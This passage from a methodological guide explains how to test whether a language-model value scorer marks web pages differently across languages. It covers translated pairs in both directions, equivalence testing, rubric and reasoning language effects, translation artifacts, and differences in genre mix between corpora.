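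Because English test collections are plentiful, a developer might translate only the English pages into Hindi. The scores would be 3.4 for the English pages, 3.9 for their Hindi translations and 3.6 for the original Hindi pages, giving a language effect of 0.5 and a content difference of −0.3. These two figures always add up to the score gap, here 0.2, so the sum is no evidence that the split is right. Without translating the Hindi pages into English, the developer would not find that the language effect on those pages is 0.7.

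Much of the published evidence comes from translating in only one direction. In the 23-language test by Zhou and colleagues, every answer was originally in English, so only the English answers were not translations. A preference for translated text could therefore explain some of English's low marks. It would not so easily explain why Hindi scored half a mark above Italian, since both sets were translations. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* included a check in the other direction, translating answers from other languages into English.

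### How can a developer show that there is no bias?

Suppose the developer improves the scorer and wants to show that English and Hindi versions now get the same marks. Failing to find a statistically significant difference would not show this, because a small study can miss a large shift, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. Psychologists often make the mistake of treating such a result as evidence of no difference. Lakens found 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the conclusion on a non-significant result.

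An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that nothing has changed. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest shift that would be too small to matter. The developer then tests two hypotheses, that the true shift is at or below minus the margin and that it is at or above plus the margin. If the developer can reject both at the 5% level, they can treat the shift as negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests uses 5% at one end.

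For translated pairs, the developer subtracts the English mark from the Hindi mark for each page and works with those differences:

90% interval = average difference ± 1.645 × (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ √(number of pairs)

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.9, then 880 pairs give an interval of plus or minus 0.05. With a margin of 0.10, there are four possible outcomes, as in these invented results:

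| Pairs | Average difference | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within the margin? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 | No | Yes | No shift worth worrying about |
| 880 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | Yes | No | A large shift |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | Yes | Yes | A real shift, but a negligible one |
| 50 | 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 | No | No | Too few pairs to tell |

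A developer who tests only for a difference would treat non-significant results from 880 pairs and from 50 pairs alike, although a shift of a third of a mark is still possible with 50 pairs. The developer would also reject the scorer with a shift of 0.04, which hardly matters.

### Choosing the margin

The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, it is too easy to see an interval from 0.08 to 0.18 and choose a margin of 0.2 to fit it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model (one stored in less memory) performed as well as the original. None had a numerical margin stated in advance.

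Some of the ways researchers have justified margins would suit a value scorer badly. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and partly because it is less than the usual disagreement between human annotators. If value marks have a standard deviation of 1, setting the margin at 0.2 standard deviations makes it 0.2 points. That is as large as the score gap between the English and Hindi pages, so a scorer could pass the test even if its bias had created the entire gap.

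*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator, sets the margin at a fraction of the natural variation among annotators, such as 0.5 or 0.8. This makes sense for replacing one annotator in a group, but it is too lenient for an average over thousands of pages, because disagreements between individual people partly cancel out and a scorer's bias does not. It also lets a biased scorer pass more easily on values that people disagree about more.

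Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample is large enough to detect. A developer shouldn't need this rule, since machine-made pairs are easy to produce in large numbers. The rule would also let a small sample justify a wide margin. It is sounder to base the margin on the gap the developer wants to interpret. A margin of 0.10 is reasonable for a gap of 0.5 marks, but for a gap of 0.2 it should probably be 0.05 or less.

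### How many pairs?

An interval of plus or minus 0.05 does not mean that 880 pairs can establish a shift smaller than 0.05. The average difference would have to be exactly zero for the interval to fit. When the true shift is zero, Lakens's approximation gives the number of pairs as:

pairs needed = [(1.645 + z) × (standard deviation of the differences) ÷ margin]²

Here z is 1.28 for an 80% chance of passing the test and 1.645 for a 90% chance. With a standard deviation of 0.9, 880 pairs give a 90% chance of passing at a margin of 0.10. A margin of 0.05 needs four times as many, about 3,500. The test is harder to pass if the true shift isn't zero. With 880 pairs and a margin of 0.10, a scorer with a true shift of 0.05 would pass half the time.

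Singh gives a similar formula but uses 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. That value suits a test with one limit, but an equivalence test has two, and the result can fail on either side. The sample sizes in Singh's tables therefore give only about a 60% chance of passing, and a developer would need samples nearly 40% larger to reach 80%.

The standard deviation depends on how consistently the scorer treats the same page in two languages. If the marks in each language have a standard deviation of 1, this formula gives the standard deviation of the differences:

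standard deviation of the differences = √(2 − 2 × correlation between the two marks)

| Correlation between the English and Hindi marks | Standard deviation of the differences | Pairs for an interval of ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | about 220 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | about 880 |
| 0 | 1.4 | about 2,200 |

A pilot study of a hundred or so pairs is enough to estimate the correlation roughly.

These numbers hold only if the pages are independent, which web pages often aren't. Suppose the 880 pages come from 88 websites, ten from each, and the differences on pages from the same site have a correlation of 0.2. The sample then gives about as much information as 310 independent pages, and the interval widens to plus or minus 0.08. The developer should therefore limit the number of pages from each site, especially in smaller languages.

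The other figures in the two-way design are less precise than the language effect. The content difference compares two sets of different pages, so pairing doesn't make it more precise. With 880 pages in each sample and a standard deviation of 1, its interval is plus or minus 0.08. The interval for the disagreement between the two orders is plus or minus 0.07 with 880 pairs in each direction, so the 0.2 in the example would be much larger than chance is likely to produce. With 100 pairs in each direction, the interval would be plus or minus 0.21, and the developer couldn't rule out that the two orders really agree.

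### Shifts that cancel

A scorer can pass an equivalence test on its average mark and still score the two languages very differently. If it marks Hindi pages 0.4 higher on honesty and 0.4 lower on kindness, its average across the two values doesn't change. If it gives every page in a set a 3 in English, but in Hindi gives half of them a 2 and half a 4, the average is still 3.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, Aya Expanse scored the same answers an average of 3.91 in Czech and 3.84 in English across four types of question, a difference of 0.07. But it scored the Czech versions 0.42 higher on reasoning questions and 0.38 lower on safety questions. Each figure comes from about 100 answers, so chance may explain some of the contrast.

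Singh measured how common such cancellation is when a language model is compressed. Two ways of compressing the same model gave accuracies 0.58 percentage points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Across 1,707 comparisons in public records, the typical share of answers that changed was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Singh compared two models answering in one language, but the same arithmetic applies to one scorer marking in two languages. Singh recommends always reporting the share of items that changed alongside the net difference, and developers could easily do this for translated pairs.

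The developer should therefore run the test for each value in the rubric and at each level of the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol's study of nine models rating social media comments for hate speech shows why the levels need checking. On a working scale, a comment should have to be more hateful to get each higher answer. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps in the models' ratings followed no consistent order, so the answers between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" did not mark increasing degrees of hatefulness. Yet the models agreed well with each other about violence, with an alpha of 0.76, so checking agreement alone would have missed the problem. Where only one or two steps were out of order, merging neighbouring answers would probably repair the scale, and the developer could do the same with a value rubric whose middle marks fail in one language.

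Testing each level takes more pages. If 880 pairs are spread evenly over five levels, each level has 176, and its interval is plus or minus 0.11. Some levels will also be rare because most web pages aren't cruel, so the developer will have to look for extra examples. These are best found with a different scorer. If pages are chosen because the scorer under test gave them extreme marks, it will tend to give their translations less extreme ones, even if it has no bias.

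Testing many values also makes it harder for a good scorer to pass on all of them. If a scorer has a 90% chance of passing on each of ten values, and the results are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing on all ten. Using about 1,440 pairs for each value instead of 880 raises the chance of passing on all ten to 90%. The developer shouldn't widen the margin instead, because that would also let through scorers with a real fault.

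### The language of the rubric and of the reasoning

A prompted language model reads a rubric along with the page, and often reasons in writing before it gives a score. The rubric and the reasoning can each be in either language, regardless of the page's language. Zhou and colleagues changed the language of the text and the instructions together. To separate the effects of each language choice, a developer has to include mismatched conditions, such as a Hindi page with an English rubric.

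This is a factorial design, in which the researcher tries every combination of several factors. With two sets of originals and two languages each for the text, the rubric and the reasoning, there are 16 averages. Only the rubric needs a new translation, and the rest of the added work is scoring. Researchers have begun to treat the rubric's language as a factor, as *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) does for language models that judge Korean support dialogues. Those dialogues are translations from an English collection, so they too cover only one direction of translation.

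The most useful factorial study so far, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), concerns moral judgment. It uses 847 personal dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese test of moral reasoning. The researchers translated each set into the other language and asked 13 models whether the narrator had acted wrongly.

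When the dilemma and the reasoning were in the same language, the models' average rates of "acted wrongly" were as follows:

| | Everything in English | Everything in Chinese | Language effect (Chinese minus English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas from the English forum | 40% | 34% | −6 |
| Dilemmas from the Chinese test | 33% | 29% | −4 |
| Content difference (Chinese test minus English forum) | −7 | −5 | |

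These four averages are real data for a two-way design. In their original languages, the Chinese dilemmas got 11 percentage points fewer guilty verdicts than the English ones. Language accounted for 4 or 6 of those points and content for the other 7 or 5, depending on which was changed first. Without translations, a researcher might have attributed all 11 points to the dilemmas. The content difference need not be cultural, because forum posts and adapted test questions differ in style and topic as well as origin.

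The table can't show whether the language of the dilemma or of the reasoning caused the shift, because both changed together. Li and colleagues therefore also tested nine of the models on English dilemmas with Chinese reasoning, and on Chinese dilemmas with English reasoning. They measured how much each model's rate of guilty verdicts rose or fell when only one language changed, and averaged the sizes of these changes across the models.

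| | Average shift when the reasoning language changed | Average shift when the dilemma's language changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas from the English forum | 7.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Dilemmas from the Chinese test | 6.9 points | 3.3 points |

Changing the language the models reasoned in shifted their verdicts about twice as much as changing the language of the dilemma. Models tended to be more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese, whereas changing the dilemma's language made some models harsher and others more lenient, and these effects nearly cancelled out across models.

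The ratio of two is less certain than the ranking. The paper's per-model rates give shifts of 11.3 points for reasoning and 7.2 for the dilemma on the English forum, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese test. These figures don't match the published averages, but the shift for reasoning is still larger. Some models also didn't always reason in the language they were instructed to use. Ernie, from the Chinese company Baidu, was instructed to reason in English about Chinese text but did so for only 37% of the forum dilemmas and none of the others. Among the six models that followed the language instructions more than 90% of the time, the shifts were 5.2 points for reasoning and 3.5 for the dilemma.

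The instruction described the model as a native speaker who thought only in that language, so it assigned an identity as well as a language. The reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long in characters, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Either the assigned identity or the shorter reasoning could account for part of the effect.

In one forum dilemma, a couple had taken in the wife's sister and her husband, who had lost their home to their child's medical debts, and asked them to stop showering together. When everything was in English, a model judged that the hosts had imposed an unnecessary restriction on guests under extreme stress. When everything was in Chinese, it sided with the hosts and mentioned that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families. Nothing in the post suggested that the family was Chinese, so the model seems to have guessed the culture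 from the language. A scorer should never do this when asked for a descriptive score or a fixed-standard verdict.

The study also shows how shifts in individual verdicts can cancel out. Changing the language of the forum dilemmas moved the rate of guilty verdicts by only 3.5 points on average, but it reversed about 18% of the individual verdicts. Changing the reasoning language also reversed about 18%. For the Chinese dilemmas, changing the language of the text reversed 16% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language reversed 13%. So reasoning language had the larger effect on the overall rate but did not reverse more individual verdicts. Rewording a dilemma in the same language would probably cause some of these reversals too.

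Li and colleagues also estimated how strongly each of several moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, influenced a model's verdicts. The order of importance stayed much the same across the four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but the overall severity of the verdicts changed. This suggests that the models mostly kept the same priorities and applied them with different strictness, which is easier to correct than a change of priorities.

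These were yes-or-no verdicts about a person's conduct, mostly from models that were current in 2025, so the effects may differ in size for value scores on web pages, but the same design can be used there. If a developer keeps the rubric and the reasoning in English for every page, the reasoning language can't contribute to the score gap, as long as the scorer follows the instruction. Ernie's record is a reason to check the language of the reasoning text itself, as well as the instruction.

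### Which mark is right?

In the invented example, the English originals average 3.4 in English and 3.9 in Hindi. The English scores may be correct and the Hindi scores too high, or the Hindi scores may be correct and the English scores too low. If the pages should score 3.0, both are too high. The same four averages fit all three possibilities, because a translated pair measures only the difference between two scores. Treating English as the reference is common and convenient, but the pairs don't show that the English scores are correct.

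Settling the matter requires a standard from outside the pairs. Li and colleagues had one for the forum dilemmas, because Reddit users had judged 54% of the writers to be in the wrong. The models judged 40% to be in the wrong in English and 34% in Chinese. The translated pairs alone show only that the models were more lenient in Chinese. The human verdicts suggest that the models were too lenient in both languages, though somewhat less so in English. But these Reddit users belong to a self-selected, English-speaking community, and readers in China might have judged the same stories differently.

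Translated pairs also cannot test whether the rubric is fair, because its norms cancel out in the subtraction, as they did in the Indonesian example. Those norms affect the content difference instead. The Hindi originals scored 0.3 to 0.5 lower than the English originals when both were scored in the same language, so they contain less of whatever the rubric rewards. More pairs would measure that difference more precisely, but the developer would still have to justify what the rubric rewards.

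## How far can the translation itself be trusted?

The language effect measured on translated pairs has two parts, because no translation keeps a page's content exactly the same:

measured language effect = scorer language bias + change in the mark caused by the translation

A translator's changes to the text can create a score difference when the scorer has no bias, or hide a real bias. Suppose a scorer marks every Hindi page 0.3 too low, and the translator tones down insults in a way that adds 0.3 to the average. The two effects cancel, so the pairs will show no shift.

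### What translation does to a page

Take the Indonesian sentence "Dia durhaka kepada ibunya", written about a grown man. *Durhaka* describes someone who has gravely wronged a parent, a ruler or God. Many Indonesians know it from the folktale of Malin Kundang, a sailor who grows rich, disowns his poor mother and turns to stone. English has no equivalent. In these invented marks, a scorer with no language bias rates the sentence and three possible translations from 0 to 5:

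| Version | How strongly it condemns the son | How much it draws on religion |
|---|---|---|
| Dia durhaka kepada ibunya | 5 | 2 |
| He disobeyed his mother | 2 | 0 |
| He was ungrateful to his mother | 3 | 0 |
| He sinned against his mother | 5 | 4 |

"Disobeyed" is weaker than the original, since it also covers minor offences such as not tidying a room. "Sinned against" keeps the original's force but makes the sentence more religious. Either choice changes at least one mark, and a developer looking only at the marks would blame the scorer for a change the translation caused.

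Politeness causes a less obvious problem. Hindi has three common words for "you", ranging from intimate to respectful. A translator working into English has to drop the distinction, and one working into Hindi has to choose a level that the English left open. Suppose the rubric rewards respect and the scorer has no bias. English pages gain 0.2 in Hindi because the translator chose the respectful form, and Hindi pages lose 0.2 in English because the respectful form has disappeared. The two-way design then gives:

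effect on the English originals = 0 + 0.2 = 0.2

effect on the Hindi originals = 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2

The two directions agree exactly, which looks reassuring, but the whole effect comes from translation. More generally:

average of the two effects = scorer language bias + ½ × (change from translating into Hindi − change from translating into English)

The two changes cancel if they are equal, as in the earlier example of a scorer that penalises translated text, but not if translation raises marks in one direction and lowers them in the other.

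A literal translation of an idiom can remove the moral point of a passage. In one of the Chinese translations that Li and colleagues used for their moral dilemmas, a woman's friend turns her into an "electric light bulb", Chinese slang for a third wheel. A scorer given a word-for-word English version might not notice that anyone had been hurt. Translated text also tends to have an unnatural style, which some scorers favour and others may penalise.

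A language model may refuse to translate abusive pages, which can hide a bias in the scorer. Suppose 5% of a sample of English pages are abusive, and the scorer gives their Hindi translations two marks too many because it misses much of the abuse. The average bias across the sample is then 0.10 marks. If the translator refuses exactly those pages, the remaining pairs show no bias. The developer still has marks for the untranslated originals, so they can easily check whether those pages scored lower than the rest, and try another translator on them.

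### Fifty thousand posts in Polish

*Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how much moral content survives machine translation. Skórski used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 51,744 English posts from Reddit and Twitter into Polish. Annotators had already labelled the English posts for five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity).

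Skórski first used an encoder to turn each post and its translation into lists of numbers (embeddings), then compared the two lists. The average similarity was 0.89, where 1 is identical and randomly matched texts get about 0.30. The encoder's developers trained it to give translations similar numbers, so a high score is better evidence that the topic and main point survived translation than that the tone did.

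A Claude Sonnet model also reviewed about 200 posts from each of ten groups and found no problem in 94.6% of the posts. About 1.5% had serious errors, such as reversed meanings, untranslated passages and needless refusals. The reviewer is from the same model family as the translator and may miss the errors the translator makes, so the true error rate could be higher.

Slang and dialect caused the most trouble, especially African American English, which the translator often had to paraphrase. Some posts came out milder and others cruder. For example, a neutral English phrase about sleeping with someone became a crude Polish one. The instructions may have caused some of this coarsening. They were to leave "smh" ("shaking my head") unchanged, but the example translation that followed replaced it with a strong Polish swear word.

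Skórski's main test was whether a classifier could still find the moral concerns in Polish, measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For the concern "care", AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random post that annotators labelled "care" than to a random post that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. For care in the Reddit posts, AUROC was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish, so the classifier would order about 7 fewer of every 1,000 such pairs correctly in Polish.

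Most of the gaps were around 0.01 to 0.02. The largest was 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter. The gap for care was almost zero in one set of tweets from a hate speech collection, but only because the classifier's score in English (0.506) was already close to chance and could hardly fall further.

Authority had the largest gaps overall, and Skórski attributes them to differences in how Poles express authority. That explanation doesn't fit the data, which are translated English posts with their English labels and include no posts written by Poles for a Polish audience. A translation error, or an encoder that handles Polish less well, is a more likely cause.

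These results are encouraging for anyone training a Polish classifier, but they don't show that a value scorer's marks would stay at the same level after translation. Like pairwise accuracy, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If translation weakened the language enough to halve every score, AUROC would stay the same, but many posts that passed a fixed cut-off in English would fail it in Polish. Skórski also trained the classifier on the Polish versions, which would let it adjust to any uniform softening. A developer should report the average difference in marks alongside AUROC.

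### Separating the translator from the scorer

Several extra versions of the same pages can show how much of a measured effect comes from the translation. In this invented example, the English pages average 3.4 and their Hindi translations 3.9:

| Version of the same English pages | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Original English | 3.4 |
| English, reworded by a language model | 3.5 |
| Hindi, first translation system | 3.9 |
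| Hindi, second translation system | 3.8 |
| Hindi, professional human translators | 3.7 |
| First Hindi version, translated back into English | 3.4 |

Rewording the pages in English raises the average by 0.1. Perhaps the model tidied up clumsy sentences and the scorer gave them higher marks. A translation system may do the same, so up to 0.1 of the 0.5 could come from rewriting alone. Rewording also provides a baseline for individual pages. If 15% of them change by a mark or more when reworded and 18% do when translated, the change of language accounts for little of the change in marks.

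Switching to the second translation system changes the result by 0.1. Comparing the two systems can't reveal a fault they share, which is a real possibility because many translation systems were trained on similar text.

With professional translators, the effect falls from 0.5 to 0.3, so about 0.2 comes from something the first system does and people don't. The remaining 0.3 may be scorer bias, but it may also include changes that any translator has to make, such as choosing a politeness level. Human translation is expensive, but a few hundred pages are enough to estimate a difference of this size.

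Back-translation, which means translating the page back into its original language, is the cheapest check and the easiest to misread. *One Model, Many Morals* used it in preparing a dictionary of moral words in several languages. Comparing the original with its back-translation keeps the scorer in one language, so scorer language bias drops out and only the effects of translation remain:

mark after the round trip − original mark = change from translating into Hindi + change from translating into English

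The result in the table is 0, which could mean that the translator changed nothing, or that translating into Hindi added 0.2 and translating back removed it, as in the politeness example. A round trip adds the two changes together, while the error in the two-way average depends on the difference between them. Back-translation therefore can't detect the kind of fault that the two-way design fails to remove. It can also hide a poor word choice, since a system translating "disobeyed his mother" back in a story about a cruel son might well restore *durhaka* from the context.

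Li and colleagues tried a second translator on the dilemmas from the English forum. Guilty verdicts fell by 5.6 percentage points from the all-English to the all-Chinese condition with the original translations, and by 2.6 points with Google Translate. Li and colleagues consider these results close because the 2.9-point gap between them isn't statistically significant. But the gap's 95% interval runs from about 0 to 7.4 points, so the choice of translator could account for all of the original shift or none of it. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the results are equivalent, which is what an equivalence test is designed to check.

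The comparison between the two kinds of language effect held up better. With Google Translate, changing the language of the reasoning still moved the rate of guilty verdicts more than changing the language of the dilemma did (7.8 points compared with 3.4).

### Do bilingual raters judge alike in both languages?

Bilingual people can read both versions of a page and judge whether the meaning changed, without involving the scorer. But their own moral judgments may depend on the language they are reading, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. In the best-known example, people who read the story in a foreign language are more likely to say they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others.

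*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 participants. The average foreign language effect was 0.23 standard deviations. It was 0.32 for personal dilemmas such as the footbridge, with no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas or everyday moral evaluations. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports another meta-analysis that also found an effect only for personal dilemmas, where it was very small.

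Few web pages involve anything like the footbridge dilemma, so everyday moral judgments matter more here, and the evidence about them is mixed. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) describes studies in which people thought queue-jumping and other violations were less wrong in a foreign language. In one of them, malicious lies seemed more acceptable and white lies less so. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, suggest that people have less access to social norms in a foreign language. If that is right, bilingual raters would give both cruel and kind pages marks closer to the middle in their weaker language, and a developer could wrongly attribute the narrower range to the text or the scorer.

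Even a modest effect would matter. If value marks have a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 0.23 standard deviations in raters' marks would make two equally good versions seem to differ by 0.23, more than twice the 0.10 margin used in the earlier example.

Choosing fluent raters should help. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024) reviewed 57 studies and found that, for personal dilemmas, the foreign-language effect was consistent among people with intermediate proficiency but not among highly proficient ones. Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023), in *Meanness trumps language*, found no effect in 52 students who had learned both Catalan and Spanish early, although a sample that small could miss a weak effect.

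A balanced panel offers further protection. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which half the participants were native Spanish speakers using English as a foreign language and half were native English speakers using Spanish. The effect depended on whether the language was foreign to the reader, not on whether it was Spanish or English. A developer could likewise recruit equal numbers of native Hindi and native English speakers. If both groups are more lenient in their second language by the same amount, the leniency cancels out in the average. It would also help to ask whether the two versions express the same view with the same force, rather than how good each one is.

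### What to publish about a translation

The translation checks that Li and colleagues published are a good model for value scoring because they include much more than a single similarity figure. Li and colleagues reported the distribution of embedding similarities, which averaged 0.71 for the English dilemmas and 0.79 for the Chinese ones. They also had five language models rate how prominent six moral concerns were in each version, and reported the correlation between the ratings (0.89 and 0.83) and the shift in the average rating (0.02 and 0.01 standard deviations). They compared their Chinese translations with versions from three other systems, and two native Chinese speakers with fluent English reviewed a random sample of translations in both directions.

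The change in the average rating is the most useful of these figures for a value scorer, because it measures the overall level of the ratings, which AUROC and correlation do not. But it pools the six concerns, so a rise in loyalty could offset a fall in care. The ratings also come from language models, whose own language bias could offset a change in the text.

Li and colleagues also give examples of idioms and brand names that the translator replaced, so readers can judge the translation for themselves. "Frenemy", for instance, became a Chinese expression meaning "plastic sister". This is a good translation, but the pair's similarity was only 0.43, so a similarity cut-off would have rejected it.

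Other examples in the list are more worrying. The instructions asked for cultural adaptation where appropriate, and the translator turned YouTube into Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, and a text message into a WeChat message. A sister-in-law who lives with her mother became a woman of about sixty, though the quoted English gives no age. Li and colleagues present these substitutions as preserving the meaning, but a story full of Chinese apps seems to take place in China, and a reader may judge a dependent sixty-year-old more harshly than a thirty-year-old. A developer testing a scorer should tell the translator to leave places, brands, ages and names unchanged.

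### The case for using only native texts

In *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, Zaghouani (2026) argues that a valid multilingual evaluation needs texts originally written in each language, because translated benchmarks keep the concepts and assumptions of the source language. Zaghouani would match documents by their purpose in each society rather than by their content, and so might compare Arabic editorials with English editorials on different subjects.

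The objection is strong against tests that only translate out of English. A scorer tested only on translated Hindi hasn't been tested on Hindi as its writers use it, with their own idioms and forms of address. Comparing native texts describes the corpus, but it can't replace translated pairs as a test of the scorer, because a gap between Arabic and English editorials could come from either the scorer or the editorials. The two-way design answers part of the objection, since half of its originals are in Hindi, and the developer can also have native speakers mark some of those originals.

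*One Model, Many Morals* tested models on native data, with moral judgments gathered separately from speakers of each language. The models reached an F1 score of 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The researchers take this to rule out translation as the main reason models do better in English. The low Hindi score doesn't prove that the models understand Hindi that much worse, because the Hindi annotators may have agreed less with one another, which would make their majority judgments harder to predict.

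A developer could also have a model write matched texts in each language from the same instructions, so that no text is a translation. Chung and Freienthal (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, using customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English. Six models wrote dialogues from the same mix of industries and customer problems, and GPT-5-mini judged 100 dialogues per model in each language. Chung and Freienthal reasoned that if the judge treated the languages alike, it should rank the six models in much the same order in each language.

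They report that the rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable across languages, but that those for coherence were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian. The coherence result conflicts with their published average grades, which put the six models in nearly the same order in all three Finno-Ugric languages and so imply correlations of about 0.8 or higher. Rankings did change a good deal on another measure, how accurately the judge could work out the original instructions from the dialogue. Claude Sonnet 4's dialogues scored 0.75 on this in Hungarian and 0.36 in Finnish.

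Even a real change in ranking might not be caused by the judge. A model may write better Hungarian than Finnish, and Chung and Freienthal acknowledge that they can't completely rule out such differences in quality. Generating the texts didn't prevent unnatural style either. Estonian speakers who read 100 of the dialogues complained of phrases that seemed translated from English.

Texts generated separately in each language may also differ in the value being scored. A model asked to write about a son's career in English and in Indonesian, for example, may well make the Indonesian son more obedient. Generated texts are useful for finding languages where a scorer behaves oddly, but translated pairs give better control over content.

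The ValuesML collection could support a test that uses both native and translated text. It contains news articles and manifestos in several languages, with human labels for which of Schwartz's 19 values the text expresses and whether it presents each as attained or held back. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* describes an English release of about 74,000 sentences made with machine translation. A developer could run a scorer on the original sentences and on the English versions, then compare both sets of scores with the human labels to see which version the scorer handles more accurately.

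The task is hard even in English, where the best system in that study reached an average F1 score of only 0.33 across the 19 values. The translations were also only into English, and news and manifestos have little in common with the shop listings, forum posts and personal blogs that make up much of a web corpus.

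## When does a remaining difference count as cultural?

In the Hindi example, the English originals average 3.4 and the Hindi originals 2.9 when the scorer reads everything in English. If the developer has checked the translations and found nothing wrong, the half-mark gap is a real difference between the two sets of pages. It is cultural only if it comes from what a community believes, admires or condemns, and not just from the mix of genres or topics.

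### Different kinds of page

Web texts from neighbouring countries can differ greatly in genre and topic, even when the countries' languages are closely related. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort 38 million texts in seven South Slavic languages by genre. News made up more than 70% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin texts but 30% to 40% of the Croatian and Slovenian ones. Forum posts made up 10% to 13% of the Bulgarian, Serbian and Slovenian texts but less than 5% of the Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin ones. News topics differed too. Sport accounted for about a fifth of Macedonian news, and politics for about a fifth of Montenegrin news. A developer who compared the Bosnian and Croatian texts would be comparing mostly news with a much more varied mix, even though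 speakers of the two languages understand each other.

In smaller languages, a single kind of source can dominate. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, report that 70% of the corpus's 1,868 language-script pairs get more than half their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A scorer would rate the documents in many of these languages as unusually devout. Those scores might be accurate for the pages, but Penedo and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to how little else is online, and partly to the language-identification tool, which had often been trained on a language's Bible translation.

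Quality ratings can also vary by source within a single language. Idahl and colleagues labelled German text from several collections and rated 21.4% of the documents from PDFs as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4% of the pages from FineWeb-2. A developer who compared German PDFs with Finnish web pages could easily mistake a difference in file type for a difference between nations.

### Six languages in one corpus

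Idahl and colleagues also used propella-1 to compare the German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish parts of FineWeb-2. Commercial bias (how far a wish to sell something shapes the text) and information density (how much of the text is substance rather than repetition) varied most between languages, while educational value and depth of reasoning varied less. Because FineWeb-2 puts every language through the same pipeline, the researchers infer that the differences probably reflect each language's web content rather than the processing.

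The inference is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. The pipeline applies the same procedure to each language with different settings. For example, it drops pages when the language identifier is not confident enough, and Penedo and colleagues set the required confidence separately for each language:

cut-off = median confidence for the language − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

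For one group of quality rules, FineWeb-2's developers chose cut-offs that would remove a tenth of each language's own Wikipedia. If Finnish Wikipedia is tidier than Italian Wikipedia, Finnish web pages are filtered more strictly. It makes sense to adapt the settings, because a word-length rule that suits English would throw out good German. But the adapted settings could also have created some of the differences between languages. Idahl and colleagues found signs that processing matters in their German comparison, where HPLT 3.0, a less heavily filtered web corpus, had more fragments and damaged documents than FineWeb-2.

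Penedo and colleagues released a version of the corpus from before the quality filters, so a researcher could test the filters' effect by running propella-1 on samples from both versions. If Finnish and Italian pages differ as much before filtering as after it, the filters are not responsible for the difference. The earlier version has already been through language identification and the removal of duplicates, so this test would not show the effects of those steps.

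The other test needs no new labels, because Idahl and colleagues have already published them for German and Finnish pages from both HPLT 3.0 and FineWeb-2. If German pages are more commercial than Finnish ones by a similar amount in both corpora, the difference more likely comes from the web itself.

Neither test would detect a fault in propella-1, which labelled all of these pages. It may detect sales pitches more readily in German than in Finnish, which would produce the same false difference in every corpus. Ruling that out requires comparing its labels for original pages and their translations, with pages translated in both directions.

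### Comparing news with news

The developer can check how much of the Hindi gap comes from the mix of pages by comparing pages of the same genre. In this invented example, each sample contains only news and forum posts, all scored in English:

| | News | Forum posts | Average | Average with the English mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pages | 60% of pages, scoring 3.8 | 40% of pages, scoring 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
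| Hindi pages | 20% of pages, scoring 3.7 | 80% of pages, scoring 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

News scores a full mark higher than forum posts in both samples, perhaps because people insult each other on forums. The Hindi sample has twice the share of forum posts, which pulls its average down. To remove this effect, the developer keeps the Hindi scores but gives them the English shares:

Hindi average with its own mix = 0.2 × 3.7 + 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.9

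Hindi average with the English mix = 0.6 × 3.7 + 0.4 × 2.7 = 3.3

The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, so the mix of genres accounts for 0.4 of the original 0.5. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations.

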